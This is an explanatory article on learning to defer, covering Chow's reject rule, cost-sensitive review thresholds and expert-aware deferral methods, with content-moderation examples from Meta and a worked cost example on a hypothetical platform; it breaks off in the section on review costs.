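# Learning to defer: when a model should ask a human expert, and what expert attention costs

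## What deferring to an expert means and how its cost is counted

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies systems in which a model decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a human expert. Expert time and the model's mistakes both cost money, so such a system needs a rule for when the model should ask.

Content moderation has many cases where the choice is hard. In 2025 a Facebook user in Ecuador commented under a photo of a singer's band and twice called another user "my cholo". The word has a long history as an insult for indigenous and mestizo people of low social standing, but many people now use it with pride or fondness. Meta, which owns Facebook, bans slurs that target people but allows self-referential or empowering uses when the intent is clear. Meta removed the comment, and the user appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.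 According to the Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), Meta then restored the comment, reasoning that Ecuadorians often use the word endearingly. A moderation model could keep such a comment, remove it or send it to a person.

### The basic terms

A label is the answer a case should receive under the rules, here "violates" or "does not violate". A classifier is a model that takes the available information about a case (the text, perhaps the image or the account's history) and outputs a label. In moderation the true label is partly an idealisation. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. The annotators agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement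 and 1 is perfect agreement. Any calculation about deferral must still treat some answer as correct, usually a majority vote or the verdict of a more careful review.

Confidence is the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its observed accuracy. For example, if a calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to each of a thousand labels, about 900 of them are right. But a model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help in choosing which posts to send to a reviewer, as when the model is right on 97% of posts and assigns 97% confidence to every one.

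Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself. A platform that sends 5 posts in every 100 to reviewers has a coverage of 95%. (Tonneau and colleagues use the same word for the share of hateful tweets that reach a reviewer, which is a different quantity.)

Error cost is the harm of a wrong final decision. Review cost is what one expert decision costs in pay and time. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a survey from 2026, set out the simplest way to combine them. A correct decision by the model costs 0, a wrong one costs 1, and a case that the model declines to decide costs a fixed amount R. For a batch of cases:

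total cost = (wrong decisions by the model) + R × (cases the model declines)

Without a value for R, a model can avoid all errors by declining every case or reach full coverage by declining none, and neither solution is useful. An operator who cannot estimate R can instead set a minimum coverage and ask for the lowest error rate among the cases the model keeps. Punzi and colleagues report a proof that the two formulations are equivalent in theory, so an operator who sets a coverage target has in effect chosen a value for R, even if no one has calculated it.

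### Deferring, abstaining, buying labels and taking advice

Deferral means passing a case to a human expert, whose decision replaces the model's. The Oversight Board's Wampum Belt case roughly followed this pattern. Meta's automated systems flagged a post about a wampum belt, an artwork made to raise awareness of what happened at Kamloops, the site of a Canadian residential school for Indigenous children. A human reviewer judged the post to be hate speech and removed it the same day. The Board overturned the removal. Because experts can be wrong, a full account of the cost of deferring has to include their errors as well as their time.

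A model abstains when it declines to answer and nobody has the job of answering instead. Older research calls this "learning to reject". *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" to distinguish abstaining from handing the decision to someone else. In its set-up, the model either predicts or outputs PASS, and after a PASS an outside decision-maker, who may have information the model lacks, decides. Training minimises the loss of the whole system, which is the sum of the model's loss on the cases it keeps, the decision-maker's loss on the cases the model passes, and any fixed penalty for passing.

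Madras and colleagues prove that abstention is a special case of deferral. If the expert's expected loss is α on every case and the penalty for passing is γ, every pass has a total expected loss of α + γ. This constant is the R in the formula above. The two problems differ when the expert is better at some cases than at others, as experts usually are.

In active learning the system also asks a person for a label, but uses it for training. The algorithm selects the examples from an unlabelled pool or stream that would improve the model most, and the benefit comes later, in predictions about other cases. A post that nobody will read may therefore be worth labelling for training even if it isn't worth deferring. A moderator's ruling on a deferred post can serve both purposes if it is added to the next training set.

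Paying for an expert's answer can also be separated from acting on it. In standard deferral, the system pays a fee and uses the expert's answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies systems that pay the fee and then correct the answer before using it, so they consult the expert without deferring in the strict sense.

Under advice, a person sees the model's prediction and decides every case. Punzi and colleagues call this human oversight. In their example, a dermatologist looks at an image of a skin lesion along with the model's prediction, then accepts or rejects the prediction. Coverage is zero because the model decides no case alone. This arrangement suits a clinic better than a social media platform. Tonneau and colleagues used a snapshot of 375 million tweets posted in 24 hours and assume that a moderator can review 100 tweets an hour. At that rate, reviewing every tweet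 once would take nearly 470,000 eight-hour shifts a day.

### Uncertainty that more data removes, and uncertainty that stays

A model can be unsure about a case because it lacks knowledge, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, or because the outcome is random, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on both. They could settle the second question with a dictionary, but no amount of study would settle the first.

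A single confidence figure does not separate uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty that it would not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin. The predicted probability of heads is one half if every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and it is also one half if the coin is known to be fair. An observer would learn a great deal from a few dozen tosses in the first case and nothing in the second. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to an agent forced to decide at once, but it starts to matter when the agent can refuse, wait or look for more information, as a model that can defer is able to do.

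What counts as randomness depends on the information the model has. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data points that overlap when the model has one measurement of each point, so even the best possible classifier has to guess in the overlap. A second measurement separates the classes completely, so the uncertainty was irreducible only for a model with one measurement. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives the practical rule that more examples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more features per example reduce aleatoric uncertainty but sometimes increase epistemic uncertainty, since a model with more inputs has more to learn.

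Moderation has a lot of both kinds. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their survey, notes that moderation guidelines are vague and change often, that messages refer to events outside the platform, and that irony and metaphor make meaning harder to determine. New labelled examples can teach a model a revised guideline, but a model that receives only the text of one comment still can't determine whether the two people in the Ecuadorian thread were friends.

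More data doesn't always reduce a model's ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample. All the training data come from region 0, where labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, a hidden bit determines the label, and nothing in region 0 carries any information about that bit. A model trained on a billion examples from region 0 would still have even odds of guessing the label in region 1, but a single example from region 1 would reveal it. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds: noise, ignorance that more of the same data removes, and ignorance that only data from a different source removes. A platform that collected its labels in Mexico might take a long time to learn what "cholo" means between friends in Quito, but a handful of labels from Ecuador would be enough.

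Whether to defer depends on what the reviewer has that the model lacks. This may be knowledge, as when the reviewer grew up in Ecuador, or information, as when the reviewer can open the whole thread. A reviewer with neither will guess as the model does, but more slowly. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* describes a nine-image Instagram carousel from Brazil. Meta removed one image for a slur that appeared only in two of the others, where the author was reclaiming it. The Board recalls an earlier case, about a poem on political protest in Argentina, in which human moderators missed the context because their review tool did not display the full carousel, a problem that better training would not have fixed.

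### What expert attention consists of

Pay is the easiest part of the cost to calculate. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that a moderator reviews 100 items an hour, based on an earlier report of 600 to 800 items a day. At the American wage they use, $20 an hour, one review costs 20 cents. They assign three reviewers to each tweet because annotators agree only moderately, so each tweet costs 60 cents. They also adjust wages for local purchasing power. For Arabic, they use Egyptian levels, which lowers the hourly rate to $4.53 and the cost of a review to under five cents. These figures exclude management, training and infrastructure.

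Deferring also causes delay. While a post waits for a reviewer, people keep seeing it or, if the platform hides it, its author goes unheard. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models that can pass queries to busy experts, counts waiting as a holding cost, separate from the cost of the review. The harm from waiting varies greatly between posts. Tonneau and colleagues found that two thirds of hateful tweets drew no interaction in their first ten minutes, while the most engaging 11% drew 80% of the early engagement with hate.

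Capacity is the number of cases that the experts can decide in a given time. When it is short, as it often is, reviewing one post also means leaving another unreviewed. Tonneau and colleagues simulated review with the moderator numbers reported by Twitter, by then renamed X, and found that the reviewers prevented an average of only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate across six languages. At that level of staffing, a needless referral costs much more than 20 cents.

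The remaining parts fall on the reviewers, and an hourly wage does not measure them. Reviewers may tire over a long shift and give the two-hundredth decision less care than the tenth, and moderators spend much of their day with violent or hateful material. Tonneau and colleagues screened their annotators, warned them about the content and let them withdraw at any time.

The review cost, whatever it includes, has to be in the same units as the error cost, because the ratio between them determines whether review is worthwhile. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, varied the cost of a missed detection and kept the rest of the system fixed. When a miss cost 5, the deferral system had a slightly higher cost than full automation, 0.275 against 0.268. Its cost was 19.2% lower than automation's when a miss cost 10, and 78.4% lower when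 a miss cost 100. In the experiments in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a wrong answer costs at most 2, and the best policy never asks the expert once a review costs 3 or more.

### An illustrative platform

To show how the cost of deferring is counted, this example uses invented figures for a hypothetical platform that receives 1,000,000 posts a day. Group A contains plain posts that the model handles well, group B contains harder ones, and group C contains posts like the Ecuadorian comment, on which the model is little more accurate than a coin flip.

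| Group | Posts a day | Model's error rate | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 1% | 9,000 |
| B | 80,000 | 15% | 12,000 |
| C | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2.9% | 29,000 |

A wrong decision costs 1 unit and a review costs 0.1. If a review costs 20 cents, as in the American wage figure above, a wrong decision costs two dollars. Using the same cost for every wrong decision is a simplification, since it treats removing a friendly greeting and leaving up a threat as equally bad, and few platforms or users would agree.

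The model is right on 97.1% of posts. Its errors are concentrated in groups B and C, which make up a tenth of the posts but more than two thirds of the mistakes. Group A still contributes 9,000 errors a day, more than group C, because it is so large. If the model decides everything, coverage is 100%, the platform pays for no reviews, and the daily loss is 9,000 + 12,000 + 8,000 = 29,000 units.

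## The view that a model should ask when it is unsure enough

The hypothetical platform loses 29,000 units a day because its model decides every post. The oldest proposal for reducing this loss is a threshold rule, under which the model defers every case whose estimated chance of error exceeds a fixed level. An operator needs only the model's confidence and the ratio of the review cost to the error cost, without data on which cases the reviewers get right. Anyone can check afterwards why a given post went to a person.

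### Chow's rule

The rule began with machines that read cheques. In the 1950s C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on recognising characters printed in magnetic ink. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, and an unnoticed misreading did more harm than a rejected digit. A designer could make the machine reject a character whenever the second-best match came close to the best, but had no principled way to decide how close the two matches had to be. Chow provided one in two papers, from 1957 and 1970, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

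Chow's 1957 paper assigns a loss to every outcome, lowest for a correct reading, higher for a rejection and highest for an error. Losses can also differ between errors, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than reading it as a nine. The machine calculates the expected loss of each action, including rejection, and chooses the action with the lowest.

The calculation is short if every error costs the same amount L, a review costs c and the reviewer is always right. Let q be the probability that the model's best answer is correct:

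expected cost of deciding = (1 − q) × L

cost of deferring = c

Deferring is cheaper when (1 − q) × L is greater than c, which gives Chow's rule:

defer when 1 − q > c / L

On the hypothetical platform, an error costs 1 and a review costs 0.1, so the model should ask whenever its answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Because the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual cases, taking the cheaper option on each case gives the lowest total that any rule using the same information can achieve.

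With two possible labels, the more likely one always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so under the formula the model should never ask if a review costs more than half as much as an error.

Chow proved that the same rule is best for an operator who sets a coverage target instead of assigning a weight to errors. Among all rules that reject a given share of cases, it leaves the fewest errors. If a rule sends reviewers a post with a 5% chance of error and keeps one with a 30% chance, swapping the two removes a quarter of an error on average without changing the number of reviews. Repeating such swaps until every deferred post is at least as uncertain as every post the model keeps produces a threshold rule.

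Theorists still compare newer methods with this rule. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) describes it as the optimal way to reject and shows that a method built on ratios of probability densities can reproduce its decisions.

### When the two kinds of error have different costs

A moderation system can leave up a harmful post or remove a harmless one, and these mistakes rarely do equal damage. Let p be the probability that a post is harmful, L1 the cost of leaving up a harmful post and L2 the cost of removing a harmless one. The platform can now do three things:

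expected cost of leaving the post up = p × L1

expected cost of removing it = (1 − p) × L2

cost of a review = c

A review is cheaper than leaving the post up when p is greater than c/L1. It is cheaper than removing the post when p is less than 1 − c/L2. Both conditions have to hold, so:

review when c/L1 < p < 1 − c/L2

The platform leaves up posts below this band and removes posts above it.

Suppose a review costs 0.1 and a wrongful removal costs 1. If missing a harmful post also costs 1, reviewers receive posts whose probability of harm is between 10% and 90%. Missing a threat of violence might cost 10, which widens the range to between 1% and 90%. Missing a mild insult might cost 0.5, which narrows it to between 20% and 90%. A post with a 5% chance of breaking the rules would then go to a reviewer as a suspected threat but stay up as a suspected insult. The upper threshold is the same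 in all three cases because it doesn't depend on the cost of a miss.

The band narrows as the review cost c rises, and it closes when c reaches L1 × L2 / (L1 + L2), which is 0.5 when both error costs are 1. If c is any higher, the platform should never ask, and a single cut-off at L2 / (L1 + L2) separates the posts it leaves up from those it removes.

An operator can also find the two thresholds from data. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that uses the ROC curve, which plots, for every cut-off, the share of harmful cases a classifier catches against the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. The method picks the two points on the curve that give the lowest total cost. A variant also limits the share of rejected cases, which suits a platform with a fixed number of reviewers.

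The rule only needs a model's probabilities to put each post on the correct side of each threshold, and they can otherwise be quite wrong. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) takes the case where both errors cost 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, so the rejection band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Once the operator knows that p is above 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96.

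### Reading a risk-coverage curve

In selective prediction, a model answers only the cases on which it is confident and is judged by those answers. Researchers report coverage, the share of cases the model answers, along with selective risk, the error rate on those cases. To draw a risk-coverage curve, they sort test cases from highest to lowest model confidence, move a cut-off along the list and plot the selective risk at each level of coverage.

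The right-hand end of the curve, at full coverage, shows the model's ordinary error rate, which is 2.9% for the hypothetical platform. Moving left means deferring the cases where the model is least confident. If the model defers group C, coverage is 98% and it makes 21,000 errors on 980,000 posts, a selective risk of 2.1%. If it also defers group B, coverage falls to 90% and the risk to 1%.

If the confidence score were useless, the model would defer right and wrong answers at the same rate, and the curve would be a flat line at 2.9%. A perfect confidence score would rank every wrong answer below every right one, so the risk would reach zero at 97.1% coverage. Real curves lie between these two. The curves of two models can also cross, so the model with the lower error rate at full coverage may be the worse choice for a platform that plans to defer a tenth of its posts.

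The curve in Chow's 1970 paper plots errors as a share of all cases, including the rejected ones, so the platform's error rate at 90% coverage is 0.9% instead of 1%. The slope of this curve is the number of errors that one more review prevents. On the platform, reviewing group C prevents 8,000 errors with 20,000 reviews, or 0.4 per review. The figure is 0.15 for group B and 0.01 for group A. The operator should keep deferring while the figure is above c/L, here 0.1, and so stop after group B. Chow proved that the slope equals the threshold when the model's probabilities are exact. Each further cut of the same size in the error rate therefore takes more reviews than the last.

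The same threshold can produce different workloads. In one of Chow's examples, the model has a single measurement of each case, and the measurements of two equally common classes form two overlapping bell curves. If the curves' centres are four standard deviations apart, a model that answers everything is wrong on 2.3% of cases. By Chow's formulas, a 10% threshold rejects 6.8% of cases and leaves errors on 0.5%. If the centres are only two standard deviations apart, a model that answers everything is wrong on 15.9% of cases, and the same threshold rejects 52% and leaves errors on 1.8%. A platform that applies the threshold from an easy policy area to a hard one may therefore send half the posts to reviewers.

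### Why moderation suits a threshold

Social media platforms get far more posts than their reviewers can read. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Meta's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers for Facebook in the second quarter of 2023. That is 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. At the rate of 100 posts an hour that Tonneau and colleagues assume, a reviewer who works 160 hours a month can decide 16,000 posts, or 0.4% of that share. The other 99.6% must be decided by a model or left unreviewed.

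Most of those posts are easy to judge. According to Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, hate speech made up only 0.10% to 0.11% of content views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020. A model can approve most holiday photographs and birthday greetings with little risk, and some violations are just as obvious. The hard cases are a small group between these extremes. Makhijani and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, give bullying as an example, because whether a comment targets someone can depend on subtle context.

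Lykouris and Weng explain why reviewers help most with posts in that middle group. They assume each post has a true harmfulness, which a reviewer can see, and an expected harmfulness, which the model estimates from similar posts. A post is harmful if its true value is above zero. If the true values are equally spread out around every estimate, a post with an estimate close to zero is the most likely to have a true value on the other side of zero, so reviewing it is the most likely to change the decision.

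### How platforms put thresholds into practice

Platforms beyond Facebook also combine automated detection with human judgement. In *SoK*, a study of 14 platforms, Singhal, Ling and colleagues (2022) describe paid contractors at Facebook and Twitter, volunteer moderators at Reddit and heavy use of automated flagging for YouTube comments. They note that most platforms do not publish the details of their detection tools. Facebook, whose parent company is now Meta, has published more than most, and its staff described the system in several papers between 2020 and 2022. Meta changed its approach in 2026, so these papers describe its earlier one.

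Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) draw on their experience at Facebook to describe how social networks usually moderate content, in *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*. Classifiers inspect content as users upload it. If a classifier is very confident that a post breaks the rules, the network may remove it at once. Trained reviewers check possible violations and any posts that users report. Everything else stays up. This is the two-threshold rule with an extra route for users' reports.

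Halevy and colleagues argue that classifiers should flag too much rather than too little and leave the final decision to reviewers, because harmful content that stays up can have severe consequences. Those consequences correspond to a large L1 in the formula, which lowers the lower threshold and sends more posts to review. The network can also move a flagged post down in users' feeds so that fewer people see it before a reviewer reaches it.

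A post's position relative to the thresholds can change after the post is published. Halevy and colleagues describe social networks that re-examine a post once it attracts a lot of engagement. Fifteen comments expressing disbelief within the first thousand views suggest a hoax, which raises p. A larger audience increases the harm if the post breaks the rules, which raises L1. Either change can move a post that the system initially ignored into the review band.

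Makhijani and colleagues describe how Facebook handled content it had decided to review. User reports and classifier flags created "jobs", which the system queued by language, region and type of suspected violation. QUEST is a simulator that let Facebook estimate the effect of a new threshold before using it, by replaying past jobs, with their classifier scores, views and final labels, under different settings. In one case study, Makhijani and colleagues simulated human checks on content that classifiers had identified. Whether a post was checked depended on its type, its number of views and whether its violation score fell below a threshold. As people checked a larger share of the content, the rate of mistaken classifications fell.

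A threshold determines which posts to review but not which to review first. Makhijani and colleagues ranked jobs by review value, meaning the bad experiences a review would prevent relative to the effort it would take. A simple version depends on predicted views, severity and review time. This follows the same logic as Chow's rule. If the harm of a missed post grows with its audience, L1 differs for every post, and a rumour about to reach 100,000 people should be reviewed at a much lower probability of harm than one that will reach ten.

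Facebook could also give priority to posts on particular subjects. One formula multiplied a post's predicted views by a weight if classifiers labelled it as being about civic affairs, health or COVID-19. In simulations, a weight of 4 achieved at least half of the possible increase in the number of widely seen posts on those subjects that reviewers checked, and only modestly reduced the number of widely seen posts they checked overall.

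All of this depends on scores being comparable across classifiers. Meta had many risk models, some handwritten and some learned, and a score of 0.7 from one might indicate more danger than 0.9 from another. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta combined their scores into a single ranking score. According to Lykouris and Weng's account, the system rescaled each model's output to predict the severity reviewers would find, then took the highest rescaled score. It multiplied severity by predicted future views to decide which post to review next.

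Avadhanula and colleagues treated calibration as something the operator has to maintain, because new kinds of violation appear and a model that was reliable last month may miss them. Meta updated the rescaling with each reviewer's verdict, using a contextual bandit, a type of algorithm that learns from the results of its own choices. The bandit also gave a bonus to uncertain scores, so that reviewers saw some posts it could learn from.

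None of these papers compares the cost of a threshold system with that of a simpler one on public data. The closest evidence comes from technology-assisted review (TAR), a form of active learning used in legal work. Lawyers preparing for a trial may have to find nearly all the relevant documents among hundreds of thousands, and they use TAR to choose which documents people read next. *TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) applied the method to 115,737 Wikipedia discussion comments and 61,232 exchanges from the question-and-answer site ASKfm, and counted how many items people would have to review to find 80% of the abusive ones.

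Letting the model choose what people reviewed reduced the cost by 20% to 55% across various conditions. For personal attacks on Wikipedia, which made up 13% of comments, sending people the comments the model was least certain about cost the least. Sending them the comments most likely to be attacks cost more, because many were near-duplicates and the model learned little from them. For rare kinds of abuse, the two approaches worked about equally well, since the model was uncertain about even the comments it scored highest.

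The experiment supports sending uncertain cases to people, but it is only indirect evidence for Chow's rule. Part of the benefit came from training the model on the new labels, whereas Chow's rule is based only on the benefit to the case itself. Yang and colleagues also used the datasets' existing labels as the reviewers' answers, so the simulated reviewers were always scored as correct.

### What the rule saves on the illustrative platform

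The hypothetical platform's threshold is 10%. Only group A has an error rate below that, so the model decides the cases in A and defers those in B and C. If reviewers are always right, the platform pays for 100,000 reviews a day and the only remaining mistakes are the model's 9,000 errors in group A.

| Groups deferred | Coverage | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
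| None | 100% | 29,000 | 0 | 29,000 |
| C | 98% | 21,000 | 2,000 | 23,000 |
| B and C | 90% | 9,000 | 10,000 | 19,000 |
| A, B and C | 0% | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Deferring groups B and C reduces the loss from 29,000 to 19,000 units, about a third. Deferring group A as well would prevent the last 9,000 errors but add 90,000 units of loss, so the platform does better to accept those errors.

The operator doesn't need to know the costs precisely. Deferring B and C is the best choice for any review cost between 0.01 and 0.15, a fifteenfold range. An operator who knows only that a review costs between a fiftieth and an eighth as much as an error would choose the same policy.

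### The assumptions behind the rule

The saving depends on the model's confidence being informative, and Chow's proof also assumes that the model's probabilities are exact. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* says that exact probabilities are impossible to know in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An overconfident model does the most damage when it keeps posts that it should pass on, for example because it reports a 5% chance of error where the true chance is 20%. Researchers are still testing how common this is, for example with *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for the reliability and calibration of language models that moderate content.

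The rule also assumes that experts are better than the model on the cases they receive. The formula counts c for each review but leaves out reviewers' mistakes. Facebook (2020) acknowledged that its reviewers sometimes took down harmless posts or left up harmful ones, and that training models on these wrong labels could make them less accurate. On the hypothetical platform, reviewers receive each day's 100,000 hardest posts. If they decided a tenth of those wrongly, the 10,000 errors would cancel the entire saving.

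Finally, c has to stay the same however many posts the model defers. Yang and colleagues assume the same c for every text because the texts in their study are short, but Makhijani and colleagues report that a review at Facebook could take from a few seconds to many minutes. Delay varies even more. Facebook considered moving an extra queue to a team in Texas, and in Makhijani and colleagues' simulation this increased the team's work by about 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, with 1,660 reviewer hours available. The average time from a job's arrival to its decision rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds. A fixed c leaves out the delay that each new post causes for the others in the queue, which is Lykouris and Weng's main objection to fixed thresholds.

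## The view that a model should ask when the expert would do better

Chow's rule sends people the cases on which the model is least confident, whether or not people are more confident about them. Madras and colleagues object that a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the person. They imagine a melanoma detector that often misses unpigmented melanomas. A threshold rule like Chow's would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor misses them even more often, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. If the doctor knows an illness well, the model should pass cases on even when it is fairly confident.

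The same reasoning applies to bias. If a judge is inaccurate or prejudiced about one group of defendants, a risk model that is unsure about that group may do harm by leaving those cases to the judge. Madras and colleagues conclude that designers should train and test the model as part of the whole system. On this view, the model should ask only when the expert is likely to do better, and by enough to justify the review.

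### The loss and the optimal rule

If an error costs 1 and a review costs c, the loss of the whole system is:

total cost = (model's errors on the cases it keeps) + (experts' errors on deferred cases) + c × (deferred cases)

As in Chow's rule, deciding a case has an expected cost of 1 − q, where q is the probability that the model's best answer is right. Deferring now costs more than the review itself, because the expert may be wrong. If e is the probability that the expert's answer is right:

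expected cost of deferring = (1 − e) + c

Deferring is cheaper when the expert's advantage is larger than the review cost:

defer when e − q > c

If the expert is always right, e is 1 and the rule is the same as Chow's. If the expert is right on 90% of every kind of case and a review costs 0.1, the model should ask when q is below 80%. That means asking when its chance of error is above 20%, rather than above 10% as with a perfect expert, but the most uncertain cases still go to the expert first. That order changes only if the expert is better at some kinds of case than at others.

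Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when reviews are free, no rule using the same information makes fewer errors than this one. They add that the analysis can easily include a review cost.

Both probabilities depend only on the model's input. The expert may see more, such as the rest of a thread, so e is the expert's success rate on all posts that give the model the same input. A model could learn from past decisions that reviewers in Quito are right about "cholo" nine times in ten, without learning how they tell a friendly use from an insult.

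### Fallible reviewers on the illustrative platform

Suppose the hypothetical platform's reviewers make mistakes too. They misjudge 1% of the plain posts in group A, 2% of the harder posts in group B, and 35% of the posts in group C, where even people who know the rules often disagree.

| Group | Model's error rate | Reviewers' error rate | Errors prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 0 |
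| B | 15% | 2% | 0.13 |
| C | 40% | 35% | 0.05 |

A review costs 0.1, so only group B is worth deferring.

| Groups deferred | Model's errors | Reviewers' errors | Cost of reviews | Total daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 0 | 0 | 29,000 |
| C | 21,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| B and C | 9,000 | 8,600 | 10,000 | 27,600 |
| B | 17,000 | 1,600 | 8,000 | 26,600 |

Chow's rule defers B and C, which costs 27,600 units a day. Deferring only B costs 26,600, so the model should keep C, the most uncertain group, even though it gets 40% of those posts wrong. A platform that was limited to 20,000 reviews and used them on its most uncertain posts would do worse than one with no reviewers.

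The reviewers' mistakes also reduce what the best deferral policy saves, from 10,000 units a day with perfect reviewers to 2,400. Group C would become worth deferring if a review cost less than 0.05 or if the reviewers' error rate on it fell below 30%. A better review tool might lower the error rate that far by showing reviewers the whole conversation.

### Training a model to defer

Unlike the operator of the hypothetical platform, who knows every error rate, a real operator has to estimate the rates from examples. Each example records the model's input, the true label and the expert's decision.

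The total loss on these examples, a count of mistakes and reviews, is hard to minimise directly. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes a tiny change to each of the network's weights in whichever direction lowers the loss. A tiny change usually alters no decision, so the count stays the same and doesn't show which direction to take. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the true one. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as the optimal rule, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule.

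Madras and colleagues used a smooth version of the system loss in which the model outputs a probability of passing the case to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag extended this loss to more than two labels and proved that the extended version is not consistent. In their image tests, a model trained with it learned never to defer, because the model's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant.

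Their own method gives the model one extra output. A moderation model would have three: "violates", "does not violate" and "defer". A function called softmax turns the three scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the model takes the action with the largest share. The loss on a training post is:

loss = −log(share of the true label) − log(share of "defer")

The second term counts only if the expert was right about the post. Every training post therefore raises the share of its true label, and posts that the expert judged correctly also raise the share of "defer".

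Suppose that 60% of the posts of some kind break the rules and that reviewers judge 90% of them correctly. The average loss is lowest when the model's shares for "breaks the rules", "follows the rules" and "defer" are in the proportion 60 : 40 : 90, or about 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47. "Defer" has the largest share. The optimal rule also defers if reviews are free, because reviewers are right 90% of the time and the model would be right at most 60% of the time. If reviewers were right only half the time, the shares would be 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the model would decide that the post breaks the rules. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the option with the largest share at the lowest average loss is always the one the optimal rule chooses, which made their loss the first consistent surrogate for deferral with more than two labels.

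### A benchmark with a simulated expert

Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats and horses. Their simulated expert was perfect on some classes and guessed at random on the rest. The main competing method trained one network to classify images and another to predict whether the expert would be right, then deferred if the second network's confidence was higher than the first's.

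With the full training set of 50,000 images, the new method beat this competitor by an average of about one percentage point. The difference was much larger when data was scarce. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five of the ten classes, the new method was right on 70.12% of test images, against 62.33% for the competitor. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to training one network instead of two.

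The proposed method had a small advantage over comparing confidences in a moderation task. The experiment used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and a simulated reviewer who was less reliable on tweets in African-American English. The method reached 92.91% accuracy, against 92.42% for comparing confidences. An oracle that knew the reviewer's error rates reached 93.22%, so there was little left to gain.

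The same experiment supports the warning about fairness. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The gap was 22.6 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 points for a reviewer who was equally reliable on both kinds of tweet. Dividing the tweets between the classifier and the reviewer by comparing their confidences widened the gap to 44.9 points. The new method did not do significantly better on this measure.

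### Estimating how often the expert is right

The rule e − q > c requires a usable estimate of e, and the 2020 method does not reliably give one. In theory, an operator can recover e by dividing the share of "defer" by the sum of the other shares. In the example above, 0.47 divided by 0.53 gives about 0.9. But the method allows the share of "defer" to exceed one half, which makes the estimated probability greater than 1.

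In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five CIFAR-10 classes and 20% of the time on the others. For 39.4% of the test images, the model's estimate of the expert's chance of being right was above 1.

Their correction replaces the shared softmax with a separate yes-or-no estimate for each output. The "defer" output then directly estimates the probability that the expert is right and always lies between 0 and 1. The new loss is also consistent. Verma and Nalisnick measured calibration error, the average gap between the estimated probability and how often the expert was right. It was 3.01% for the new method and 7.58% for the old one, even after they rounded the old method's estimates above 1 down to 1. Accuracy did not fall on hate speech, galaxy images or skin lesions.

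Because the estimates are separate, the probabilities of the labels no longer add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick also acknowledge that models of this type may perform poorly when data is scarce or one class is much rarer than another. This is a drawback for moderation, since hate speech is much rarer than other content on Facebook.

### Adding the price of a review

Both losses were designed for settings where the only drawback of asking an expert is that the expert may be wrong. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues found in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022) that adding a fixed penalty for each expert review makes the model a worse classifier, even on its training examples.

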